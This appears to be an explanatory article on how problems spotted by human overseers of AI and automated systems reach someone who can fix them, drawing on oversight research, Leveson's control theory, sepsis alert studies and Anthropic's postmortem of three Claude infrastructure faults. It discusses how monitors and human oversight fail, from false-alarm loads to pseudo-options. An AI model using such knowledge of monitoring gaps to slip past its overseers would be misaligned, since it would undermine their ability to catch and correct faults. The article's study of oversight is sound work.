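# Communication channels that turn human oversight of automated systems into fixes

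## What human oversight is and the six steps from a problem to a fix

Human oversight means having people monitor an automated system and intervene in it to reduce the harm it may do. Examples include a hiring manager checking the scores that software gives to job applicants, a radiologist reading a brain scan that an AI tool has already marked up, and an engineer watching a software agent work through a task. Hospitals, employers, public agencies and AI companies all rely on people in this role. The problems these people notice get fixed only if someone who can change the system hears about them early enough and then changes it.

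*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a working definition of human oversight from a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. Under this definition, oversight is deliberate work by people whom an organisation has chosen and trained for it. They monitor how the system runs and what it produces, and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. Several people or organisations often share this work. Oversight is effective, under the same definition, to the extent that it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm.

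An overseer is a person whom an organisation assigns to monitor a system and to intervene or call for intervention. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) uses "oversight person" instead because of the connotations of "overseer" in the United States. An overseer may also track a system's performance or make engineering decisions, but Sterz and colleagues do not count those tasks as oversight. Gaube and colleagues do, so a developer who follows a model's results over months and then retrains it is an overseer in their scheme. Their wider definition is more useful for asking how problems get fixed, since much of the fixing happens in that kind of work.

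### Overriding an output and repairing a system

An override corrects or rejects one output of a system without changing the system. For example, a radiologist deletes a wrong finding from a patient's report, but the next patient's scan goes through the same software. A system repair changes the model, software, data, rules or use of a system so that the same error does not recur.

Medical device makers have long used a similar distinction. The Global Harmonization Task Force's *Guidance on corrective action and preventive action and related QMS processes* (2010), which regulators and manufacturers wrote together, separates a "correction", which removes a detected fault, from a "corrective action", which removes the fault's cause. (QMS stands for quality management system, a company's documented way of keeping its products safe.) The guidance gives the example of a research report that fails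 to name the supplier of a circuit board. If staff know the rule and one person slipped, adding the name is enough. If the name is missing from several reports and staff don't know the procedure, the company should fill in what it can and also investigate the procedure. If nobody can recover the name, the company can only address the cause.

Automated systems present the same range of cases. Many errors are one-offs that an override can fix. Others are discovered too late to override. By the time someone notices that software wrongly screened out a job applicant, that person may have taken another job, and only repairing the software can help the next applicant. The Task Force also wants manufacturers that only make corrections to keep tracking them, because many small corrections together may justify an investigation. Overrides can be counted this way only if they are recorded.

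Overseers usually have power over a system's outputs and operation. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the human oversight provision of the EU's AI Act, includes the powers to reject or reverse an output and to stop the system, but not the power to change the system so that an error does not recur.

### The six steps

Between the first sign of an error and a confirmed repair lies a path of six steps.

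| Step | What comes in | Who acts | What goes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Outputs, logs, alerts, complaints | An overseer, a user or someone the system affects | A suspicion that something is wrong |
| Report | The suspicion and the evidence for it | The person who noticed | A record that other people can read |
| Route | The record | Whoever receives reports | The same record, ranked by urgency, in the hands of a named person or team |
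| Decide | The record, plus whatever else is known about the fault | Someone with authority over the system | A decision to leave, restrict, pause or change the system |
| Repair | The decision and a diagnosis of the cause | People able to change the model, software, data, rules or use | A changed system |
| Check | The changed system and the original report | Someone who tests the system or follows its results | A confirmed fix, or a reopened case |

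The process may start with an incident, in which a system caused harm or broke a rule or limit, or with a near miss, which could have caused harm but did not. Sometimes the first sign is an alert, an automatic message that a measurement has crossed a set limit, but a person still has to read the alert.

A channel is an agreed route by which information about a problem travels from whoever sees it to whoever can act. Most terms used to describe channels refer to the routing step. Triage means sorting incoming reports by urgency and assigning each to someone. Escalation means passing a report to someone with more authority or expertise, either by choice or because a time limit runs out. The owner is the person or team at the end of the channel, who must answer the report and has the authority to change the system.

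The Task Force's guidance describes much the same steps from the middle onwards. A manufacturer investigates a fault, looks for the root cause, chooses and verifies actions, carries them out, and then gathers data over time to see whether they worked. If they did not, the manufacturer restarts the improvement phase. A slide from the FDA, the American regulator of medicines and medical devices, shows a similar cycle that includes a separate item for getting information about a problem to the people directly responsible for quality. The steps do not always happen in order. The Task Force lets a company stop shipments before anyone knows the cause, so a company may make a first decision early and replace it later.

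In a hypothetical hiring case from Gaube and colleagues, different people carry out the steps. Software transcribes recorded job interviews and scores each applicant from 0 to 100. Poor audio causes transcription errors, which are more common when English is not the applicant's first language and can lower the score. A hiring manager has a tool that displays audio quality and error rates, and can ignore a doubtful score and judge the applicant without it. The manager then reports to a technician, who compares scores across groups of applicants, and to compliance officers, who assess whether the pattern is unfair. Either the technician or the compliance officers can stop the software.

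These roles have two weaknesses. Gaube and colleagues noticed that two formally designated overseers could both fail to take responsibility, as happens when a problem is reported to two people but assigned to neither. Also, none of the interventions they list repairs the transcription software. The manager can ignore it, the technician can stop it and the compliance officers can suggest solutions, but somebody else has to write the new version.

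### Layers of oversight

Gaube and colleagues' framework has two main layers. The task layer contains the job to be done, the AI system, the people who use it and the rules they work under. The oversight layer contains the overseers, any tools that help them, and the organisation around them. The oversight layer has at least three parts because a single overseer can rarely see or do everything.

In real-time oversight, an overseer reviews individual outputs as they appear and can halt, change or override one before it does harm. Systemic oversight covers many cases, often over days or weeks. Interventions include recalibrating, retraining or redesigning the system, and changing how people work with it. Compliance oversight enforces the law and contracts, for example when a hospital's compliance officer responds to patients' reports by ordering that a model be retrained.

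Within each of these, overseers repeat the same loop. They monitor, assess the risk, decide, intervene, and monitor again to see what the intervention did. An intervention doesn't have to act on the system directly. Overseers who find a risk they can't remove can flag it to another layer, or pass on information that helps the people there assess it. Channels carry these messages between layers. The loop describes the ongoing work of one group of overseers, while the six steps trace one problem as it moves from group to group.

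The layers consist of roles, and one person can fill several. A radiologist who uses a diagnostic tool, overrides its mistakes and reports odd patterns is both a user and a real-time overseer.

Teams of the framework's co-authors filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and radiology, and found that doing so exposed gaps they might otherwise have missed. They did not measure whether organisations that use it catch or fix more errors. The framework describes who could do what, and the radiology case illustrates it best.

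### One scan, many scans, and the vendor

The case is hypothetical. A hospital uses an AI tool to check head CT scans for bleeding inside the skull. The tool moves suspect scans up the reading list, highlights regions of concern, gives a probability of bleeding and drafts wording for the report. It does worse on scans blurred by movement, scans of patients who have had surgery, and scans with harmless calcium deposits that can be mistaken for bleeding.

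A radiologist sees that the tool has misread a scan. Judging that the error puts the patient at risk, the radiologist overrides the tool and rewrites the report, which corrects the error for this patient. The radiologist has full authority over the diagnosis and can call the stroke team or ask for a second opinion, but has no say over how the model works or which patients the hospital uses it on. To help the next patient, the radiologist can only report the discrepancy.

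A clinical safety officer instead works from clusters of overrides, alert rates, incident reports and IT tickets. Suppose the tool misses bleeds on images from one make of scanner, and eight radiologists each see one such miss in a month. Each radiologist sees an isolated case, and only someone who sees all eight can tell that they are related. That is possible only if every radiologist left a record. The safety officer also cannot rely on statistics alone because, as Gaube and colleagues point out, aggregate figures can hide clinically important errors.

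The problem then reaches the people who can decide what to do about it. A radiology governance committee limits the tool to certain patient groups. The clinical lead suspends it for the affected kinds of case, informs the hospital's digital health team, and reports the fault to the vendor. Restricting the tool already repairs the system in a sense, because the error can't recur in patients the tool isn't used on. But the model still has its fault, and so does every copy of it in other hospitals. The hospital can demand retraining, but where the vendor controls the model, the vendor has to do it. Gaube and colleagues list this "vendor dependency" among the constraints on the hospital's oversight. Their worked sequence stops when the report goes to the vendor. It doesn't cover the vendor's answer, or how the radiologist would learn that the tool was safe to use again.

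Under the EU's AI Act, the vendor is a provider and the hospital is a deployer. In the European Commission's *Article 3*, which contains the Act's definitions, a provider is a body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is a body that uses a system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. A company that builds a system for its own use can be both. The EU did not change either definition when it amended the Act in July 2026.

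The chain can include more than two organisations. A provider may have built its product on another company's model, so the part that needs repair is two organisations away from the overseer. Hospitals also sometimes send night-time scans to outside reading services, which may use different AI tools, so the person who spots a fault may not work for the hospital.

The same applies outside radiology. In the insulin case, a person with diabetes wears a pump that adjusts its own doses. The wearer can override a dose or switch the automation off, a clinician can change the treatment settings, and the manufacturer issues new software. Clinicians routinely review the data every quarter, and sooner only if someone reports a safety incident. Without a report, up to three months could pass before an expert sees the data from a faulty pump. Sterz and colleagues discuss a university that uses AI to assess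 applications, and suggest that the overseer may only need to disregard a bad recommendation and then forward the issue to the provider.

The path from a problem to a fix is sometimes shorter. A small team that writes and runs its own software can notice and repair a fault the same day, with conversation as its only channel. In air traffic control, as Gaube and colleagues describe it, much of the path stays inside one organisation. Controllers tell supervisors, supervisors tell the design and safety teams, and controllers hear back about changed procedures. System changes often have to run in simulation for several weeks without an incident before anyone relies on them.

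For AI more generally, people in the field describe the links between organisations as weak. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US standards agency NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) drew on three workshops and 87 papers. They found that a lack of information sharing about data, model components and incidents was a problem across different kinds of monitoring. These findings reflect the views of practitioners and researchers, and don't measure how many reports get lost. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) observed biologists and computer scientists testing AI agents in a laboratory. They came to the compatible view that overseeing AI is as much a matter of communication between people as of control over the machine.

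## Why oversight fails without information, time and authority

A person can monitor an automated system all day without preventing any harm. In the hypothetical case of the head CT scans, the radiologist can correct one patient's report but cannot influence how the model works. Sterz and colleagues propose four conditions that an overseer must meet to reduce risk.

Sterz and colleagues hold that an overseer is effective if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. Epistemic access means knowing enough to recognise a risk and choose an action that would reduce it. Self-control is the ability to choose an action and carry it through. An overseer with fitting intentions wants to reduce the risk and gives proper weight to the interests of users and other people.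 Each condition is a matter of degree, and how much is enough depends on the setting.

An overseer can lack any one of power, knowledge, self-control or good intentions while having the other three. If overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, the overseer lacks self-control, however good the displays and stop buttons are. A racist overseer of university admissions could have full power and knowledge and use them to mark down applicants of colour. Intentions can also go wrong more ordinarily, when an overseer's duties conflict. Suppose an HR manager has to invite only the best candidates to interview and also has to correct unfair scores. These duties conflict if the only way to correct the scores is to invite people who look weaker on paper.

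Sterz and colleagues point out that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together enough to make someone morally responsible for an outcome. An organisation that appoints an overseer without giving them power or information therefore can't fairly blame them for the harm that follows.

A lack of time undermines the listed conditions, though time isn't one of them. An overseer with a few seconds to respond to a warning may not work out what is wrong, and one with a split second to override an output may not reach the button. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) make much the same point in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, a perspective piece on AI in everyday use. They say that if reviewers lack time, evidence or authority, human review can remain in name only.

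### Controls that change nothing

Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to let an overseer influence a system. Examples include a broken stop button and any action by an overseer whom everyone in the workplace ignores by default. An option can be unattractive and still be real. Halting a whole production line for no reason would be foolish, but it is a real option because the line would stop.

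Organisations can unintentionally discourage overseers from using the options they have. Having to explain an override may make overseers more attentive, but Sterz and colleagues warn that it can also deter them from overriding. Overseers who must file a report after each override may leave an output alone, even when they know it is wrong, if they doubt they could justify overriding it.

A reporting form can be a pseudo-option too. In Sterz and colleagues' university example, forwarding a bad recommendation to the provider works only if somebody there reads the message and can get the tool changed. Otherwise, the overseer can affect the outcome of this application but not how the tool handles later ones. The form looks the same either way, so the overseer may use it for months before realising that the reports change nothing.

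This exposes a limit of the four conditions, which describe one person. Sterz and colleagues allow several people to be responsible for the same risk if each meets the conditions, but for simplicity they leave out groups that meet them only jointly. Fixing most faults in bought-in software takes such a group, because one organisation has the evidence and another can change the software. A channel between the two organisations gives the overseer some causal power over the system, but how much depends on what the people at the other end choose to do.

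Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, reach a similar view by separating control from oversight. In their terms, control acts on a system before or while it runs, and oversight mostly detects and remedies failures or creates incentives to avoid them. They argue that oversight meant to prevent harm needs a control to work through. An anomaly detector, for example, prevents harm only if the person it alerts can intervene. They also describe systems in which a human is present only to satisfy a formal requirement, because the designers never built the system to act on that person's judgment.

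### What control theory adds

Engineers have a similar, older list. Nancy Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) treats accidents as failures of control and takes four conditions for controlling any process from a 1956 work by Ashby. The controller must have a goal, a means of affecting the process, a model of how the process behaves, and a way to observe its current state. A thermostat meets all four with a set temperature, a switch for the heating, a simple rule about what heating does to a room, and a thermometer. Wahlström and Rollenhagen (2013) apply the same conditions to safety management in organisations.

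Leveson's goal corresponds roughly to fitting intentions, and her means of acting to causal power. She has no counterpart to self-control, because her conditions also apply to controllers such as thermostats, which don't need it. More usefully, she splits epistemic access into understanding how the system works and having data on what it does. An overseer who sees all the data may still misread it because of a wrong idea of how the system works, and training would help with that. Training would do little for an overseer who understands the system well but has no data on what it did last week.

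Overseers need to understand the organisation as well as the machine. Leveson's later book, *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), describes how a Milstar satellite was lost because of a typing error in data loaded into the launch system's software. Each developer thought someone else was testing the software with the actual data, but nobody was. Two overseers make the same mistake when each assumes the other has reported a fault.

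Feedback can also mislead. In major accidents including Three Mile Island, the control room received a signal that power had reached a valve, and operators took it to mean that the valve had moved. An automatic reply thanking someone for a report has the same weakness, because it confirms only that the message arrived.

Leveson's classification of control flaws groups time lags with feedback that the designers never provided. Her book divides active protection into detecting a hazard, measuring it, diagnosing it and responding, all of which must be complete before a loss occurs. Late feedback can therefore be as bad as none for preventing that loss, although it may still help prevent the next one. It can even be worse than none if people think it is current. For example, a manager might approve a model based on last month's error rates when the model has since changed.

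Fast information is often less accurate, so a good design may combine it with slower, more accurate information. Water utilities measure leftover chlorine for a quick sign of possible contamination, and also analyse water samples, which takes longer but is more accurate. Another common remedy for delay, according to Leveson, is to give responsibility to people lower in the hierarchy who get the information sooner.

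Two disasters show why good information isn't enough. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* was lost, people in the programme knew that the second of two seals in a rocket joint did not provide a true backup. According to Leveson's book, nobody entered this in the database at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, and the people who decided to launch did not know it. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) writes that audits at the Texas City oil refinery alerted the company to serious risks before the explosion but led to no intervention, and that management put short-term profits ahead of process safety. A better database might have helped at NASA, but it would have done little at Texas City because management lacked the necessary safety goal.

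### Whether requiring oversight can do harm

If the conditions are this demanding, a law that only requires a human overseer may achieve little, and Green (2021) argues that it can make matters worse. He examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, as the EU's data protection law does, and others stress human discretion, as Canada's directive on automated decision-making does. Green concludes that people mostly cannot do what these policies ask. They follow bad advice from algorithms, reject good advice, and are poor at judging how accurate a prediction is. He also told the *Financial Times* that overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule, in a comment excerpted by the University of Michigan's Ford School (2025).

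He also argues that required oversight legitimises flawed systems and lets vendors and agencies avoid accountability. In a hypothetical case, an agency wants to buy software that scores benefit claims for fraud, and critics object that the scores are unreliable. The agency promises that a caseworker will review every score, which helps to get the software adopted but does not make the scores any better. The caseworker has three minutes for each file and no information about how the software produced the score, and so nearly always accepts it. When a family wrongly loses its benefits, the vendor blames the caseworker, who had the final say, and the agency points out that it followed the policy.

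Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, cites research suggesting that people initially trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is in the loop. If that human can't do the job, the extra trust is misplaced. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes having a human in the loop as fast becoming the default safeguard for government AI in the United States.

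Laux responds that institutions should be designed with the expectation that overseers will fail. He distinguishes first-degree overseers, who can influence a decision while it is being made, from second-degree overseers, who check and correct decisions afterwards, for instance by reading system logs. Either kind may lack competence or have bad incentives. Laux borrows a remedy from democratic theory, which holds that people can reasonably trust a government because its institutions have distrust built in. He proposes six principles for oversight: justification, periodical mandates, collective decisions, limited competence of institutions, justiciability and accountability, and transparency.

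Sterz and colleagues object to dismissing human oversight before anyone has settled when it counts as effective. They cite studies in which people caught errors by automated systems. They also cite work on systems that give a person a short set of possible answers, built to contain the correct one with a chosen probability. On some tasks, people who had to choose from that set made more accurate decisions. Task design can therefore change how well people perform, which counts against the claim that they are simply unfit to oversee machines.

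The two sides partly agree, since Green also wants an institutional solution. Under his proposal, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the agency's case before the algorithm could be adopted. By "human oversight" Green means people reviewing single decisions, so his criticism applies strongly to a caseworker with three minutes per file, but less to an analyst who compares thousands of outcomes and can demand a repair.

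One weakness of the replies is that they are only proposals. Laux derives his principles from political theory, and Sterz and colleagues describe their paper as conceptual and say that parts of it need considerable empirical research. Neither work shows that organisations fixed more faults after following its advice. Until someone shows this, Green's demand for evidence seems the right default, and an agency that relies on overseers should have to show that they catch errors under working conditions. But his checks come before adoption, so somebody will still have to notice a fault that first appears in the second year of use and report it to someone who can fix it.

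### Losses along the path

Simple arithmetic shows how much can go wrong between a problem and its fix. The numbers below are illustrative, not measurements of any real organisation.

If each of the six steps (notice, report, route, decide, repair and check) independently succeeds for 90% of problems, only 53% of problems (0.9⁶) will end in a confirmed fix. Each step would still look respectable if audited on its own.

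Suppose five steps each succeed 95% of the time and a sixth succeeds only 30% of the time. The share of problems fixed is 0.3 × 0.95⁵, or 23%. Making the five good steps perfect would raise this only to 30%, while raising the weak step from 30% to 60% would double the share fixed to 46%. An organisation therefore gains more by finding the weak step before improving anything else.

Which step is weak doesn't change the result of this calculation, but it greatly affects whether anyone notices the weakness. A manager can count the reported problems that are waiting for repair. If problems go unreported, the organisation may conclude from the small number of reports that it has few problems.

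In practice, the steps are unlikely to be independent. A glaring fault with an obvious cause tends to pass easily through all six, while a subtle one may be hard to get through any of them. In the extreme case where the same 10% of problems fail at every step, the organisation fixes 90% of problems, rather than the 53% it would fix if the steps were independent. More faults get fixed, but those missed are always of the same kind and may harm the same people every time.

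### The cost of delay

A problem can do a lot of damage before someone fixes it. For example, a system that makes 1,000 decisions a day and gets 2% of them wrong makes 20 errors a day. This assumes that the error rate stays constant, reporting is instant once someone notices the fault, and the first repair works.

| Step | Days taken (illustration) | Wrong decisions in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 10 | 200 |
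| Route | 3 | 60 |
| Decide | 14 | 280 |
| Repair | 30 | 600 |
| Total | 57 | 1,140 |

Here, more than half of the errors pass after the organisation has decided to act, while engineers work on the repair. Noticing the problem accounts for less than a fifth, though it is often the step people worry about most.

Suppose instead that the person who receives the report on day 13 can pause the system. By then it has made 260 wrong decisions, and pausing it for the remaining 44 days prevents another 880. The pause also delays about 43,000 correct decisions, at 980 a day, or 49 for every wrong one prevented. The delay may be justified if a wrong decision means a missed bleed in the brain and doctors can read the scans themselves in the meantime. It probably isn't justified if the decisions are routine payments to people who need the money that week, and a mistaken payment is easy to reverse.

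If all the errors fall within an identifiable tenth of the cases, the overseer can pause only those. This prevents the same 880 wrong decisions and delays only 3,520 correct ones, or four for each error. The overseer has to know where the errors fall to do this, so better information lets them use their authority to pause with less disruption.

If no one can pause the system, a day saved at any step prevents 20 wrong decisions, but if someone can, only days saved before the pause do so. Days after the pause add to the backlog of correct decisions. Leveson's remedy of moving responsibility closer to the information would mean letting the overseer who noticed the fault on day 10 pause the system without waiting for the report to reach someone else. This would prevent another 60 wrong decisions. However, an overseer who sees only a few cases may stop a system that is working properly.

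### Two channels and one manager

A second channel can protect against lost reports. Suppose each of two channels gets 60% of problems to someone who acts on them. If the channels fail independently, both fail for 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, of problems, and the other 84% reach someone who acts on them.

If both channels pass through one manager, the second may not help. In the worst case, the manager receives every report but still acts on only 60% of problems, the same share as with one channel, and ignores the rest however often they are reported.

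In a milder, more realistic case, each channel delivers 75% of problems to the manager, who acts on 80% of those that arrive. With one channel, the manager still acts on 60% of all problems (0.75 × 0.8). With two channels, at least one report arrives for about 94% of problems, so the manager acts on 75% of the total. Adding more channels would help a little, but could not raise that share above 80%.

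Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which one cause disables several safeguards at once. Leveson's 2026 paper lists it among the reasons redundancy fails. The common cause can be a workplace culture as well as a person. Assessments of the culture at the Texas City refinery agreed that staff were discouraged from reporting safety problems upward. Such pressure would weaken every internal channel at once, however many the company set up.

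Shared ignorance has a similar effect. Manheim and Homewood observe that further review can make up for reviewers who make mistakes, but not for reviewers who lack the understanding to find a given type of failure. A second radiologist may catch what a tired colleague missed, but the second reading adds almost nothing if the fault shows up only in a comparison of different makes of scanner that neither radiologist sees. A second channel is most useful when it draws on different evidence and reaches the owner by a different route, as when a hospital's safety officer compares results across scanners and can write to the vendor directly.

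## Detecting problems in a running system

An organisation can learn about a fault in a running system from logs, performance measures, checks on incoming data, automated monitors, complaints, and the staff who use the system. These sources provide different evidence, so one may reveal a fault that another misses.

| Source of warning | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Logs (records of what the system received and did) | The details of a case, once someone knows which case to look at | Anything nobody chose to record, and effects outside the system |
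| Performance measures | A drop in accuracy, speed or reliability | Faults in a small group of cases, which barely move the average |
| Checks on incoming data | A new kind of input, or a different mix of cases | Faults that occur with ordinary input |
| Automated monitors | Known kinds of bad output, across every case | Kinds of bad output that the designers did not foresee |
| Staff who use the system | Outputs that look wrong to an expert | Plausible errors, and patterns spread over many colleagues |
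| Complaints | Harm that people feel and can trace to the system | Harm that people don't notice or blame on something else |

Measuring a system's accuracy requires correct answers, which often come late or not at all. A hospital may learn only from a second scan days later that its AI tool missed a bleed, and an employer never learns how a rejected applicant would have performed. Rao and colleagues list missing reference data among the barriers to monitoring, along with the lack of agreed baselines for judging whether a system has got worse.

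Checks on incoming data avoid this wait. They look for drift, a change in the data after launch. If scans from a new make of scanner rise from 5% to 30% of the total, a check can detect this the same day, but someone still has to test whether the tool reads the new scans badly. The checks also can't detect a problem when the data look the same but the right answer has changed, as when a benefits agency has new eligibility rules and its software still applies the old ones.

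Logs are mostly useful after another source has given people reason to suspect a problem. Even then, the evidence may be scattered, because one request can pass through a hospital's records system, a vendor's server and a third company's model, each with its own log.

Staff and members of the public can notice problems that nobody thought to measure, but their reports are a biased sample. In workshops that Rao and colleagues drew on, participants warned that people ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when unhappy. People can't complain about software if they don't know it was used to judge them, and staff may be reluctant to report what they see.

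### What practitioners find hard

Rao and colleagues held their three workshops in April and May 2025. One had 33 participants from federal agencies, another had 26 outside experts, and the largest had 157 people from a NIST consortium on AI. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme, and the team sorted excerpts from the literature the same way.

A review of workshop comments and published literature divided monitoring into six categories. Functionality monitoring checks whether the system still works as intended, and operational monitoring checks whether the service runs consistently. Human factors monitoring examines how people and the system interact. Security monitoring looks for vulnerabilities to attack and misuse, compliance monitoring looks for breaches of laws and rules, and large-scale impacts monitoring looks for widespread effects on people's wellbeing. Human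 factors took up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, so researchers may be neglecting something practitioners struggle with.

Several barriers arise because one organisation has information that another needs. A developer doesn't know what its customers' users do with a model unless the customers monitor this and share what they find. Activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and promises to business customers may also prevent sharing. Companies have little incentive to publicise incidents that reflect badly on them. Those that do want to report have no central body to report to, and incident databases each use different criteria. Some participants did not know where to report bad model behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. Others said that organisations often have no plan for what to do when a monitor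 detects something odd, and one asked who could act on anything that was found.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms if the problem it is meant to detect is rare. Suppose a system handles 1,000,000 sessions, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor catches 95% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, so it raises 95 real alerts and 9,999 false ones. The monitor classifies 99% of sessions correctly, yet fewer than one alert in 100 is real.

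A team that reviews 500 alerts a day needs 20 days to clear this queue. If the reviewers take the alerts in random order, a real one waits ten days on average. The team can keep up if the million sessions arrive over 20 days or more. If a million arrive every day, the backlog grows by about 9,600 alerts a day.

One remedy is a stricter threshold. If the monitor catches 80% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, it raises about 1,080 alerts, which the team can review in just over two days. However, it also misses 15 more harmful sessions, which nobody reviews.

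Ranking keeps all the alerts but puts the most suspicious first. Suppose 76 of the 95 real alerts are in the top-ranked tenth. Reviewers reach those within about two days. The other 19 are among the remaining 9,100 alerts, and if new high-ranked alerts keep arriving, reviewers may never get to them. These 19 are likely to be the cases that least resemble known kinds of harm, so reviewers may keep missing the same type of problem.

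If similar alerts are grouped into 500 groups of about 20, the team can open one alert from each group in a day. This saves a lot of work when all the alerts in a group have the same cause, such as a harmless phrase that repeatedly sets off the monitor. But if a group contains one real alert and 19 false ones, a reviewer who opens one at random has a 5% chance of finding the real one, so dismissing the whole group after checking one alert would usually miss it.

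Random sampling is better for estimating how common a problem is than for finding each case. A sample of 500 alerts would contain about five real ones, which is enough to roughly estimate the share that are real, but it would miss about 90 others. It therefore makes sense to spend most reviews on the top-ranked alerts and some on a random sample of the rest.

Sampling works much less well for finding the five harmful sessions that the monitor missed. They are among about 990,000 unflagged sessions, so a random sample of 500 has only about a 1 in 400 chance of including one. The team would therefore struggle to learn from ordinary traffic alone whether its monitor catches 95% of harmful sessions.

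### Ignored alerts in hospitals

Hospitals have long used automated alerts, and a well-studied example is for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Epic, an American maker of patient-record software, sells a model that predicts which patients will develop sepsis. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the first version on 38,455 hospitalisations, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18% of hospitalised patients, according to *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, a summary by NHLBI, the US institute that supported the research. These figures imply that only about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis. Changing the alert threshold could have reduced either missed cases or false alarms, but only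 by increasing the other.

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems, each of which had first tuned it on its own patients' data. The new version did better than the old one at every site, but at a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case that began within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would greatly reduce the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones would still be false.

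The score threshold needed to catch 60% of cases also ranged from 14 in one health system to 37 in another, on a scale of 0 to 100. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore miss many more cases or get many more false alarms than it expected. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations still used the original version.

People who receive many false or unimportant alerts may develop alert fatigue, paying less attention to all alerts, including the real ones. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a 2025 review, cites research in which doctors overrode 49% to 96% of warnings about drug interactions, depending on the health system. It also cites evidence that clinicians pay less attention to each alert when they receive more alerts per patient visit.

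However, a high override rate doesn't prove doctors are ignoring good advice. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* covers 38,409 warnings of "very severe" interactions at a teaching hospital between 2019 and 2021. Prescribers overrode 88.2% of them. When pharmacists reviewed overrides, they made a recommendation in only 3.2% of cases, which suggests most of the overrides were reasonable. One combination of two kinds of blood thinner accounted for about half of all the warnings, so a better rule for that combination could have removed a large share of them. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, a 2026 review, recommends that managers also track response times, the reasons for overrides and what happens to patients afterwards.

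A hospital has to check a model on its own patients to find out how it performs on them. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports a US government-funded survey in which 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Of these, 79% had evaluated or monitored at least some of their models after launch, including 58% that had done so for all or most of them. Another 18% said they did not know. Only 38% of independent hospitals had checked all or most of their models, compared with 62% of hospitals in larger systems.

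These figures probably overstate how much continuous monitoring goes on. The survey question covered "post-implementation evaluation or monitoring", so a hospital that had tested its models once after launch could answer yes. Also, only about half of the hospitals responded. Three-quarters of the hospitals using predictive AI said that more than one person or group was accountable for evaluating it. Sharing accountability may provide a second look, or each person or group may assume that another is doing the work.

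### Three faults in Claude

Many people can complain about a system for weeks before its developer finds the cause. This happened at the AI company Anthropic in August and September 2025, when three overlapping faults made some answers from its Claude models worse (Anthropic, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, 2025).

| Date (2025) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5 August | A routing error began to send some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8% of the model's requests. |
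| Early August | Users began to report worse answers. |
| 25 August | A wrong setting on some servers began to corrupt answers, for example by putting Thai or Chinese characters into English text. |
| 25 or 26 August (the account gives both) | New code for choosing each next word exposed a hidden fault in a compiler, the software that translates code for the chips. |
| 29 August | A routine change in how the company spread traffic across servers sent more requests to the wrong ones. Complaints jumped. |
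| 31 August | In the worst hour, the routing error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. |
| 2 September | Anthropic reversed the wrong setting. |
| 4 September | It released a fix for the routing error and reversed the new code for the model Haiku 3.5. |
| 12 September | It reversed the code for the model Opus 3 too, after noticing user reports that fitted the same fault. |
| 16 September | The routing fix had reached all of Anthropic's own platform. |

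Anthropic opened its investigation only in late August, because the first complaints were hard to tell apart from the usual variation in feedback. While the routing error lasted, about 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users got a run of poor answers while others saw nothing wrong.

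Before releasing a change, Anthropic normally ran benchmarks and safety tests, had engineers try the model, and gave the change to a small group. The tests missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still gets the task right. The test results also varied too much to reliably distinguish working software from broken software. Privacy rules made the faults harder to reproduce by limiting engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback.

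Anthropic knew online complaints were increasing but had no clear way to link them to particular changes. Each fault caused different symptoms, at different rates on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change, which seemed routine.

An overall complaint rate can hide a small fault. Suppose that users normally complain about 2% of answers, but about half of those from the wrong servers. If 0.8% of requests go to those servers, the overall complaint rate rises only to about 2.4%, which an engineer could mistake for an ordinary bad week. If each complaint recorded the server and software version that produced the answer, the engineer could see that the complaint rate was about 50% on one type of server and 2% on the others.

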